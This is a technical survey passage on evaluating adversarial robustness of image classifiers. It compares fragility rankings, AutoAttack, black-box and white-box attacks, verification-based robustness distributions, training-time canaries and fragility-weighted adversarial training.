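Comparing robust accuracies, which most papers report, is not a substitute for comparing rankings, as ten invented inputs show. The network classifies all ten correctly. Perturbation sizes are in L∞ steps of 1/255, and X and Y are two black-box attacks.

| Input | Reference | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| L | 2 | 4 | 9 |
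| M | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| N | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| O | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| P | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Q | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| R | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| S | 15 | 22 | 15 |
| T | 20 | 21 | 20 |

At a budget of 8, attacks X and Y each break four inputs, so both give a robust accuracy of 6/10. Both also have a median perturbation of 9.5. But X breaks K, L, M and N, while Y breaks M, N, O and P. X has a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the reference and a top-3 precision of 1, compared with 0.55 and 0 for Y.

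Y looks better than X by some measures. It finds the reference value for seven of the ten inputs, and its average perturbation is smaller (9.9 against 10.4). But all its errors are on the three most fragile inputs, which the evaluator most wants to find.

Keeping the smaller of the two results for each input gives a robust accuracy of 4/10, the same as the reference. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting robustness this way, by taking the worst case for each input before averaging. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the network still classifies x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. They report

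mean over x of [min over a of f(a(x))],

instead of picking the single attack with the lowest average. In the example, the first gives 0.4 and the second 0.6. They acknowledge that the two are often very close in practice.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack follows this rule. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from four attacks and count an input as broken if any of them succeeds:

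- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size and follows the usual training loss, cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- **APGD-T** is the same search with a different loss. It aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB-T** looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack** is the random search described earlier, with 5,000 queries.

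Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a bad choice can make the attack fail. APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.

The second loss corrects a problem with cross-entropy. When the network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large number causes this without changing any prediction. APGD-T therefore uses a variant of the difference of logits ratio,

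DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 with the first class correct, this is −2/4 = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if all three logits are 100 times larger. On one CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 81.3%, APGD-CE left 79.7% of images correctly classified, but APGD-T left only 41.2%.

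Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks whose developers had published a robust accuracy, and they measured a lower accuracy for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks, and more than 30 for eight of those.

AutoAttack alone can't provide a reference ranking, however, because it reports only whether it broke each input at one budget. Even running it at ten budgets would sort the inputs into at most eleven groups.

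### Ensembles that look for the smallest perturbation

Scionis and colleagues combine attacks that each return a distance. Their attack frontier is the smallest distance that any attack in the pool finds for an input, and a fair test needs it as the reference value. Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they select a subset that needs less. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack brings the results closest to the frontier for the amount added. They publish ensembles limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes through the network, counting both forward passes and gradient computations.

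They measure closeness by "optimality", which compares the curves of robust accuracy against budget. If no attack result exceeds the largest distance on the frontier, D, and the network classifies every input correctly, their definition reduces to

optimality = (D − average distance the attack finds) / (D − average frontier distance).

Distances above D count as D. At 12,000 passes, the L∞ ensemble averaged 99.57% optimality on 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues hadn't used to build it. If the frontier distances average 10 steps of 1/255 and the largest is 40, the ensemble overshoots them by only 0.13 steps on average, so few large changes in order are possible.

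Optimality is a weaker indicator of ranking quality when it is lower. With the reference column in the ten-input table as the frontier, Y has an optimality of 83% and X has 81%, although X ranks the inputs far better.

The ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 10 of the 13 networks under L∞ and on 12 under L2. At the standard L∞ budget, however, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points of robust accuracy. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network under L2, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the 12,000-pass ensemble left 15.5%, so AutoAttack had missed at least 48 of the 1,000 images.

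### How much a single attack misses

A single attack takes less computation than an ensemble, and recent work has narrowed the gap in strength between them. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which tries to increase the highest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability. Its first stage uses only one of these probabilities, and its second uses their difference. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for some of the adversarially trained networks tested in the paper. "Mixing" is the paper's label for two of the defences, and the last column combines PMA with 16 other attacks.

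| Images | Network | PGD with cross-entropy | PMA | AutoAttack | 17 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RWRN-70-16 | 73.98 | 71.10 | 71.10 | 71.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing | 74.96 | 68.43 | 68.06 | 67.07 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 59.47 | 57.35 | 57.26 | – |
| ImageNet | Mixing | 67.55 | 58.65 | 58.31 | – |

PGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy 2.2 to 6.9 points above AutoAttack's on the ten CIFAR-10 networks, and 2.0 to 9.2 points above it on 11 ImageNet networks. On the worst ImageNet network, at least 9% of the images withstood PGD but not AutoAttack. PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every network, and took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time on CIFAR-10. The 17 attacks together lowered robust accuracy to 0.1 to 0.3 points below PMA's figure on nine of the CIFAR-10 networks, and to 1.4 points below it on Mixing.

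These gaps give a lower bound on the number of inputs the weaker attack misjudges, but they don't show where those inputs belong in a ranking. The weaker attack may still order the most fragile inputs correctly if the misjudged inputs have minima just inside the budget. But if some have very small minima, like K and L in the example, the top of the list is wrong.

Faster attacks make it possible to evaluate many more inputs. Attacking a million images takes 100 million gradient steps at 100 steps per image, while AutoAttack can use up to 4,900 steps per image, or 4.9 billion in total. Xie and colleagues assembled a million images, CC1M, from a public collection of captioned web pictures. These images have no class labels, so an attack counts as successful if it changes the network's original prediction, which is also the criterion for the minimum adversarial perturbation. Xie and colleagues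 report a significant gap between robustness on CC1M and on the ImageNet test images, so a fragility threshold set on one collection may not suit another.

They removed outliers by keeping only images whose surroundings in the data had a typical complexity, estimated from another network's features. This cleans up a noisy collection, but it may also remove unusual images that a fragility ranking should find.

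### The same attack in different software

An attack's name doesn't guarantee its strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which tested 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AttackBench gives every attack the same number of passes and records the best perturbation it finds. Many libraries instead return the last perturbation, even if an earlier one was smaller.

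On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib library but only 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details like the loss function and the number of restarts. They also found attacks that crashed or mishandled class labels, and some that couldn't use a different budget for each input. This last limitation especially hinders ranking, because finding an input's smallest successful budget means trying budgets suited to that input.

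Faulty white-box software could therefore make a black-box ranking appear to disagree with white-box evaluation. Using two implementations in step 2 of the test would help catch this.

### How well white-box rankings agree with one another

White-box attacks also rank inputs differently from one another, and how much they disagree indicates how much agreement one can reasonably expect from a black-box method. Raina and Gales measured this disagreement on three undefended networks per dataset, comparing each of the other attacks with FGSM. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations.

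| Attack compared with FGSM | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.840–0.951 | 0.900–0.947 |
| BIM (similar to PGD, without the random start) | 0.866–0.950 | 0.914–0.946 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.820–0.945 | 0.910–0.928 |
| L-BFGS (an early optimization attack) | 0.825–0.938 | 0.907–0.936 |
| JSMA (Papernot and colleagues' attack on selected pixels) | 0.838–0.901 | 0.899–0.912 (two networks) |

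These correlations are high for such different attacks. FGSM takes a single step and usually produces a perturbation much larger than the minimum, but it still ranks the inputs much as stronger attacks do. An attack can therefore rank inputs reasonably well even if it estimates perturbation sizes poorly.

Two scores can be highly correlated and still disagree about which inputs are most fragile. If they follow a joint normal distribution with a Spearman correlation of 0.85, they share about 63% of their top 10% and about 47% of their top 1%. Real scores may not follow that distribution, so top-k precision has to be measured separately.

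None of these results shows that black-box rankings agree with white-box ones. All six attacks use the network's derivatives, so they may make the same mistakes, and a label-only search makes different ones. The networks were also undefended, and gradient-based attacks can differ much more on defended networks, as the gap between APGD-CE and APGD-T showed.

### Black-box and white-box attacks on the same inputs

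No published study appears to measure the rank correlation between the minimum perturbations found by a query-based black-box attack and those found by a white-box attack on the same inputs. Most comparisons report only one average or median per network.

White-box results depend on how well the researchers ran the attack. In Brendel and colleagues' experiments, the Carlini–Wagner attack's median perturbation was 8% to 48% larger than that of the label-only Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10 and all three ImageNet networks. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) attributes results like this to the set-up, because Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner with one fixed setting for the trade-off between perturbation size and success, whereas the attack normally searches for the best setting.

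That paper also compares Carlini–Wagner with its own label-only attack, which minimizes the distance to the boundary over all directions. When both attacks had to reach a chosen wrong class, the label-only perturbations were 25% longer on average, at 1.77 against 1.42 on MNIST and 0.237 against 0.190 on CIFAR-10. The label-only attack used about 58,000 queries on MNIST and 141,000 on CIFAR-10. The average lengths don't show whether the two attacks rank inputs identically, as they would if every perturbation were 25% longer.

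Croce and Hein's results allow a rough comparison at the level of individual inputs. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so the two disagree only when Square Attack fails to break an image and another attack in AutoAttack succeeds. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in their main comparison, at a budget of 8/255, the two agreed on 90% to 93% of test images.

The agreement is weaker for the fragile images alone. On Mądry and colleagues' network, AutoAttack broke 43.1% of the images and Square Attack, with 5,000 queries, broke 34.0%, or 79% of the ones that AutoAttack broke. On the other nine networks, Square Attack broke 66% to 79% of the images that AutoAttack broke. These figures cover one perturbation budget, so they don't show whether the images Square Attack missed were very fragile or breakable only near the limit of that budget.

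*BlackboxBench* (2023) examines why PGD can succeed on an image while NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from class scores, fails or needs many more queries. It plots the paths of both attacks on easy, medium and hard images. PGD's path loops and crosses itself near the boundary as it keeps adjusting its direction with the true gradient. The plots suggest that how much harder the attack is for NES varies from image to image. This is the kind of error that would change a ranking, but the plots don't measure how much the order changes.

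Ngnawé and colleagues came closest to a full test when they compared the confidence margin with estimated minima and found that the two agreed well on most adversarially trained networks. A query-based attack that takes thousands of times as many queries would be worth running on such networks only if it did clearly better, and nobody seems to have checked whether one does.

### When the white-box attacks fail

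When the two methods disagree, sometimes the error is in the white-box reference rather than the black-box method. In **gradient masking**, a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary away from the inputs, as with the rounded pixels in Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER. White-box attacks then fail or find only large perturbations, while black-box attacks that don't estimate gradients can still succeed.

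Croce and Hein documented a clear case in a 2020 CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The table gives the percentage of images still correctly classified after each attack, at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

| Attack | Access | Images still correct |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 79.28 |
| FAB-T | white-box | 79.28 |
| APGD-CE | white-box | 39.99 |
| APGD-T | white-box | 32.34 |
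| Square Attack | black-box | 20.44 |
| all four | both | 18.50 |

The white-box attack FAB-T broke none of the test images. At least 11.9% of all the test images withstood APGD-T, the best of the white-box attacks, but not the black-box Square Attack. A reference ranking based on APGD-T would treat these images as robust, and a black-box method that correctly ranked them as fragile would be penalized.

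Carlini and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a black-box attack outperforms a gradient-based one. The gradient-based attack has more information, so it should nearly always do at least as well, both on average and on each input. They advise examining any inputs that only the black-box attack can break. They also suggest checking at least 10,000 random perturbations per input, because random noise shouldn't succeed where a white-box attack fails.

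Black-box attacks can also beat white-box attacks on less suspicious networks. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network correctly classified 90.57% of the images under both APGD-CE and APGD-T, but 88.56% under Square Attack.

Black-box search can do worse than white-box attacks on networks that make random choices when they classify. The same picture can get different scores on different queries, which misleads a search that keeps or rejects each change based on small differences in score. On one such CIFAR-10 defence, with 82.4% accuracy, Square Attack left 78.6% of images correctly classified, while the white-box attack APGD-CE left 48.8%. Croce and Hein averaged 20 outputs at each step to help Square Attack, but they also cut it to 1,000 steps.

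The reference in step 2 should therefore include at least one black-box attack, but not the one under test, because including its results would inflate the agreement. Scionis and colleagues use only gradient-based attacks and list masked gradients as a limitation. Their method would also work with black-box attacks, because it needs only a distance for each input. An evaluator should also count how often the method under test finds a smaller perturbation than the reference. Each such case proves that the reference was wrong for that input, and many such cases suggest that the gradients are masked.

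### Predicting difficulty before the attack

A different kind of white-box ranking needs no attack at all. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* tries to predict how many steps an attack will need to make an object detector miss a person in a street scene. The detector, YOLOv8s, reports a person if its confidence s is above a threshold τ. The researchers define the margin as g = log s − log τ, and compute two more quantities at the unaltered picture: b, the length of the margin's gradient, and κ, the margin's curvature in the steepest downhill direction. Their score, Quad-CLEVER, is

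2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg)).

The score is the distance at which a quadratic approximation of the margin reaches zero. With no curvature, it reduces to g/b, the margin divided by its slope. For example, a confidence of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.25 give g = 0.69. If b = 2, the score is 0.35 with no curvature and 0.38 with κ = 1, because the slope flattens as the margin falls. A picture with several people gets the lowest of their scores, since the attack succeeds as soon as one person disappears.

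The researchers then attacked each picture for up to 500 steps and recorded when the first person vanished from the detector's output. They used PGD and TOG, an attack designed for object detectors, on two sets of pictures.

| Pictures | Spearman correlation with PGD's steps | Spearman correlation with TOG's steps |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 0.975 | 0.607 |
| EventPed | 0.922 | 0.701 |

On BDD100K, 85% of the pictures in the hardest fifth by Quad-CLEVER were also in the hardest fifth by PGD. On EventPed, 73% were, and chance would give 20%. The hardest fifths for the two attacks overlapped by 71% on BDD100K and 80% on EventPed, so difficulty depends partly on the picture and partly on the attack.

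The number of steps and the size of the perturbation are closely related in this experiment, although the study distinguishes between them. Each step has an L2 size of 0.005. If PGD always moves that full length in roughly the same direction, an image that takes 100 steps needs a perturbation of about 0.5, and one that takes 200 steps needs about 1.0. Quad-CLEVER estimates distance, so it should predict PGD's step count well. TOG follows a different objective, and the lower correlations show that a distance estimate predicts its step count less well.

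The ranking was also somewhat useful for deciding how many attack steps to give each picture. Giving more steps to pictures with higher scores, instead of assigning the same step counts at random, raised attack success rates on BDD100K by 5.8 percentage points for PGD and 5.0 for TOG. On EventPed, the rates rose by 1.7 points for PGD and 0.07 for TOG.

Quad-CLEVER requires one gradient and one curvature calculation per detected person, so it takes far less computation than CLEVER, which uses thousands of samples. But someone without access to the model's internals can't compute either quantity directly, and sampling the detector's scores in random directions would give poor estimates.

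## What the most fragile inputs say about worst-case robustness

A fragility ranking orders only the inputs someone chose to rank, even if it agrees well with white-box attacks. Calling the top-ranked inputs the model's "worst case" is ambiguous, because the phrase can mean the worst perturbation of a given input, the worst input in a test set, or the worst input the model could ever receive.

Attacks and certificates deal with the worst perturbation of each input. Robust accuracy is also based on the worst perturbation, but it averages over inputs, which hides how fragile the failing ones are. The robustness–perturbation curve that Scionis and colleagues use shows more, because it plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. But if only one input in a thousand is extremely fragile, the curve drops by a tenth of a percentage point, which is easy to miss.

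A ranking is a way to look for the worst input in a test set, the one with the smallest minimum adversarial perturbation. It can't identify the worst input the model could ever meet. Over all possible pictures, the smallest minimum is trivially zero for any classifier that uses more than one label, because some pictures lie arbitrarily close to its decision boundary. It is more useful to ask what share of the pictures a service will receive are extremely fragile. A test set can help to estimate that share, but only for the kinds of picture it contains.

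All three meanings also depend on the norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench under several norms and found that worst-case robustness across the norms was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than robustness under L∞ alone. Models trained against L∞ attacks were weakest under L1, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixel values.

### How fragility is spread across inputs

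The best evidence on the most fragile inputs in a test set comes from networks small enough to verify. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied 12 ordinary MNIST networks, using up to 100 training and 100 test images for each. Their verifier, given enough time, either proves that no perturbation within a budget changes the prediction or finds one that does. By running it at different L∞ budgets, they found the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction for each image, to within 0.002 in nearly all cases.

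There was no clear relationship between a network's smallest minimum and its median, so robustness on typical inputs is a poor guide to robustness on the most fragile one. The network with the highest median had one of the lower smallest minima. At a budget of 0.012, 93% of its correctly classified training images were robust, compared with 100% for another network. At 0.04, 66% of its images were still robust, compared with 49% for the other network.

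For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found the minima consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this could let researchers judge a network without verifying many inputs. Relying on the fit is reasonable for typical inputs but risky for the most fragile ones. With 100 images, the smallest minimum represents roughly the lowest 1%, and the test is insensitive to the ends of a distribution, so a good fit gives little information about the lowest 0.1%. Most of the adversarially trained networks didn't fit a log-normal distribution.

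These nearly exact minima can also be used to test how well a ranking transfers from one network to another. Between pairs of networks, the Spearman correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where it ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. Raina and Gales found that fragility is largely shared between models, which might lead one to expect much stronger correlations. The networks here were small and fully connected, so larger image models may agree more, but the most fragile input for one model is not always the most fragile for another.

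### What a ranking adds to random testing

Suppose that 0.1% of the inputs a model receives are extremely fragile. The chance that n random inputs include at least one of them is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 9.5% for 100 inputs and 63% for 1,000. Reaching 95% takes 2,995 inputs.

A ranking helps if scoring an input takes much less work than attacking it. Suppose an evaluator can score 10,000 inputs, ten of which are extremely fragile, but can run a strong attack on only the top 100. Whether those 100 include a fragile input depends on the ranking's recall, the probability that a given fragile input reaches the top 100. If each of the ten does so independently, the chance that at least one is attacked is 1 − (1 − recall)¹⁰.

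| Recall | Chance of attacking at least one fragile input | Chance of attacking the most fragile input |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (random choice) | 9.6% | 1% |
| 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 30% | 97% | 30% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 90% |

A mediocre ranking is enough to show that a model has extremely fragile inputs, but finding the most fragile ones requires a very good ranking.

These odds are optimistic. A score may miss a whole type of fragile input, in which case the ten are likely to be found or missed together. With a recall of 30%, the chance of attacking at least one could then be as low as 30%. The attack may also break only some of the fragile inputs it tries. At 70%, the effective recall drops from 30% to 21%, and the chance of success falls from 97% to 91%. Finally, a random set of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no extremely fragile input for a ranking to find.

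Finding no fragile inputs among the top-ranked ones proves nothing about the inputs the evaluator didn't attack. If 100 random inputs all survive an attack, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the same attack would break fewer than 3% of inputs. The evaluator can't draw that conclusion from 100 top-ranked inputs without knowing the ranking's recall, because the model may have no fragile inputs or the ranking may have put them all lower down. The second explanation is a real possibility for a method like SPADE, whose choices had lower CLEVER scores than random ones on only five of eight networks.

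It therefore makes sense to attack some inputs from the top of the ranking and some chosen at random. The random inputs support statistical conclusions about the whole population. They also help test the ranking, since the top-ranked inputs should be easier to attack successfully than the random ones.

When failures are too rare for plain sampling, *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) estimates their probability with adaptive multi-level splitting. This method draws random inputs, keeps the ones closest to failing, draws new ones near those, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept, so keeping a tenth in each of six rounds gives an estimate of one in a million. The method needs the model's outputs but not its gradients. However, it measures how common failures are under a chosen distribution of inputs, so an attacker may still find a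 failure even when the estimate is low.

### Testing many regions at once

*Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) presents MuL2, a tool that searches around many inputs at once and needs only labels.

1. Choose 1,000 or 2,000 inputs that the network classifies correctly, and an L2 radius r.
2. Draw a random point at distance r from one of the inputs, and move any impossible pixel values back into range.
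3. Submit the point. If its label differs from the original input's, count it as a fault.
4. Discard the fault if the point also lies within r of a chosen input from another class, because the label may be right to change there.

Downing and Bultan report the number of faults and the fault coverage, which is the number of distinct pairs of true and wrong class among those faults. In two hours on the same 1,000 MNIST images, MuL2 found 10,798 faults on LeNet1 but only 554 on LeNet5. On ImageNet, with 2,000 images, it found 1,310 faults covering 132 class pairs on ResNet50, and 909 covering 194 pairs on Inception-v3. The radii for the two ImageNet networks differed, so these counts don't show which is more robust.

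MuL2 perturbs inputs in random directions, which rarely point towards the boundary. If boundaries are roughly flat, most faults must come from inputs whose distance to the boundary is much less than r. MuL2 is therefore a plausible filter for extremely fragile inputs, but it will miss inputs that only a well-aimed perturbation can break.

The published fault counts don't rank inputs, because a thousand faults could all surround one picture or be spread across a thousand. An evaluator could easily count faults per input instead. The same problem affects the comparison with DeepRover, a black-box attack that stops at the first fault it finds on an input. MuL2 found more faults than DeepRover in two hours, but further faults around the same picture do little to help locate the worst input.

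### Planting weak cases during training

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) create weak cases instead of searching for them. They use canaries, which are examples that an auditor plants in the training data to see how the trained model treats them. The idea comes from privacy audits.

1. Train a reference model on the unaltered data.
2. Score each training image by m − ε‖∇m‖₁, where m is the gap between the reference model's logits for the true class and the runner-up. This estimates the smallest gap an attacker could reach within an L∞ budget of ε.
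3. Take the 1% of images with the lowest scores (500 on CIFAR-10) and replace their labels with the runner-up class.
4. Train the defended model on the altered data.
5. Keep the canaries that the model classifies with the planted label, and use PGD to look for a perturbation that restores the true one.

The table compares PGD's success rate on correctly classified test images with the share of learned canaries it restored. The budget was 8/255. MART and TRADES are variants of adversarial training.

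| Defence | Ordinary attack success (%) | Canaries learned (%) | Learned canaries restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training with PGD | 36.82 | 67.40 | 91.10 |
| MART | 35.49 | 80.60 | 88.59 |
| TRADES | 38.65 | 98.00 | 64.29 |

In a PGD-trained model, a budget of 4/255 was enough to restore 61.13% of the learned canaries. The model's robust accuracy was 51.31%, close to the 49.43% of a model trained without canaries, so the standard evaluation did not reveal these weak points.

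The gap between 36.82% and 91.10% doesn't measure how much standard evaluation understates fragility, because the two attacks have different tasks. An ordinary attack has to break a correct prediction, while the canary attack has to undo a wrong one that conflicts with what the model learned from thousands of similar images. Jung and Szyller's controls suggest that this difference explains much of the gap. They matched each canary with an unaltered training image of the same class and a similar score. The model mistakenly gave 23.8% of these controls the runner-up label, and PGD corrected 99.16% of those mistakes with an average perturbation of only 2.82/255.

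Choosing fragile images also mattered less than the headline figure suggests. When Jung and Szyller picked both the canaries and their wrong labels at random, the model learned only 3% of the canaries, but PGD still restored 80% of those. Choosing images by score mainly made the planted labels easier to learn. A more direct test of the score would be to attack low-scoring images that the model classifies correctly, without changing their labels.

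The certified radii were, on average, five to seven times smaller for canaries than for ordinary images. With randomized smoothing, the average L2 radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. With CROWN-IBP, a method that trains networks to have provable bounds, the L∞ averages were 0.0459 and 0.0090. The attack never restored a label within a certified radius, so the guarantees held.

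The audit assumes white-box access to the model, access to the training data, and control over training. Jung and Szyller note that the framework could also use black-box attacks. A developer could plant the canaries and let an outsider test them with a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump, but an outsider can't audit a finished model this way.

They repeated the scoring with three reference models that differed only in their random seed, a check that matters for any fragility ranking. The scores had Spearman correlations of about 0.88, but any two models shared only 125 to 134 of their 500 lowest-scoring images, about half the number expected if the scores were jointly normal.

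### The worst class

Fragility also varies by class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 networks under AutoAttack, on average and for the weakest class. For CIFAR-100, it reports accuracy on the weakest tenth of the classes instead of the single weakest class.

| Images | Training method | Average (%) | Weakest class or classes (%) |
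|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard adversarial training | 46.44 | 16.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | BAT | 48.18 | 20.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 48.17 | 25.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | the paper's own method | 50.25 | 31.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | standard adversarial training | 21.78 | 2.30 |

BAT and TRADES have almost the same average, but their weakest classes differ by more than five points. Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. But chance can produce large gaps in small samples. If the true figure were 50% for all ten classes and an evaluator attacked 20 images from each, the lowest measured figure would average about 33%.

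The weakest class is often the same from model to model. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) splits the GREAT Score by class for 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Cats scored lowest on 13 of them and dogs on the other four. Because the GREAT Score is a rescaled confidence gap that gives misclassified images zero, this partly reflects which animals the models confuse without any attack. Two ImageNet models have a class that scores 0.000 because they misclassify essentially every image in it, so the score doesn't show that those images are easy to attack.

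Shah and colleagues also conclude that robustness is less equal across classes in more robust models, because the gap between the best and worst class grows with the overall score. But models whose scores are all close to zero can't have a large gap. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, is lower for the more robust models in their own results. It is 0.105 to 0.142 for the five highest-scoring CIFAR-10 models and 0.192 to 0.327 for the five lowest.

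Robustness can differ between classes even on an easy task. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024) verified up to 100 training and 100 test images of each digit on three MNIST networks. Most networks had significantly different distributions of minima for different digits, and the same digit could be much more robust on one network than on another.

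These differences between classes complicate the evaluation of a fragility score. A score that only detected whether an image shows a cat would have a positive rank correlation with the true minima on most CIFAR-10 models, but it couldn't distinguish a fragile cat from a robust one. Computing the correlation within each class would reveal this failure. An evaluator who attacks only the top of the overall ranking may test only cats and dogs, and miss a truck that is more fragile than any of them. Attacking the top few inputs from every class reduces that risk.

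## Whether fragility rankings improve adversarial training

Adversarial training normally treats every training image alike. The developer attacks each one within the same budget and minimises the average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), yᵢ),

where x̃ᵢ is the i-th image after the attack, yᵢ is its label, f is the network and ℓ is the loss. A fragility ranking would let the developer treat fragile images differently, but researchers disagree about how. Some want to train harder on them, with larger perturbations or more weight in the average, because they lie where the decision boundary most needs to move. Others want to limit the influence of the hardest images, because a network can fit those only by memorising them and becomes less robust on new images when it does.

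Whoever trains the network has its parameters, and PGD computes gradients at every training step, so black-box scores lose their main advantage in adversarial training. They are worth using only if they rank training images better than gradient-based scores or take less computation.

### Larger budgets for images with high SPADE scores

*SPADE* tests the first proposal. Cheng and colleagues scored each training image from the outputs of a pre-trained network, without using gradients. They ran PGD training with a larger budget for the k highest-scoring images and a smaller one for the rest. For comparison, they trained some networks with one fixed budget and others with the same two budgets assigned at random.

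The first table gives accuracy in per cent for a small network, LeNet-5, on MNIST. The attacks had an L∞ budget of 0.4, and each figure is an average over eight runs.

| Training budget | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed at 0.4 | 94.38 | 76.89 | 71.45 | 70.23 |
| 0.2 or 0.4 at random | 97.81 | 87.89 | 84.22 | 83.09 |
| 0.2 or 0.4 by SPADE score | 97.28 | 91.65 | 89.37 | 88.46 |

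Under the strongest attack, ranked budgets beat the fixed budget by 18.23 points and random budgets beat it by 12.86. Ranking therefore added 5.37 points, and most of the improvement did not require it.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a ResNet-18 and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts. Budgets are in steps of 1/255.

| Training budget | No attack | Attack budget 2 | Attack budget 4 | Attack budget 8 |
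|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed at 8 | 81.57 | 75.28 | 67.92 | 50.35 |
| fixed at 12 | 76.93 | 71.41 | 65.58 | 51.62 |
| fixed at 14 | 75.12 | 70.12 | 64.64 | 51.79 |
| 12 or 14 at random | 76.09 | 70.87 | 65.73 | 51.77 |
| 12 or 14 by SPADE score | 81.38 | 75.74 | 69.19 | 53.61 |

The ranked method did best under all three attacks, and beat random budgets by 1.84 points at a budget of 8. Random mixing had no visible benefit this time, since its result of 51.77% fell between those for the two fixed budgets.

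### Whether the ranking caused the gains

On CIFAR-10, the ranked method also differed from the others by skipping the attack on any training image that the network already misclassified. Cheng and colleagues used this rule to raise accuracy on unattacked images. They took it from earlier work, including Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman's *Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2019), but they don't report using it in the random baseline.

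The skipping rule probably explains much of the result. Without it, a mixture of budgets 12 and 14 should give a clean accuracy between the 76.93% and 75.12% of the fixed budgets, as the random mixture does, but the ranked method reached 81.38%. Under attack at budget 8, the network trained with ranked budgets still classified correctly 65.9% of the test images it had classified correctly without an attack, compared with 68.0% for the network trained with random budgets. The ranked network's higher robust accuracy therefore comes from its higher clean accuracy.

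The random baseline may also have used a different mix of budgets. The ranked method gave the larger budget to 45,000 images, or 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set. If the baseline chose between the two budgets with equal probability, its average budget was 13, compared with 13.8 for the ranked method. A fair baseline would give the larger budget to 45,000 images chosen at random. The ranking also does little more than identify the 5,000 *least* fragile images, which are then attacked slightly less.

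The paper reports the MNIST budgets inconsistently. The text gives a budget of 0.3 for both groups of images, in which case the ranking would have had no effect on training. The results table lists 0.2 and 0.4, which is more plausible because the random baseline used the same pair. If the 45,000 figure applies here too, 75% of the images got the larger budget, and the average budget was 0.35, compared with 0.3 when the two budgets are randomly assigned in equal shares. The paper reports no result for a network trained with a fixed budget of 0.3.

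A budget of 0.4 is also an odd choice for MNIST. Yang and colleagues found that the closest two training images from different classes are 0.737 apart in L∞. Because 0.4 is more than half that distance, an attacker can turn both into the same image, so no classifier can be robust on both. Few pairs may be this close, but giving the larger budget to images that resemble another class makes such conflicts more likely.

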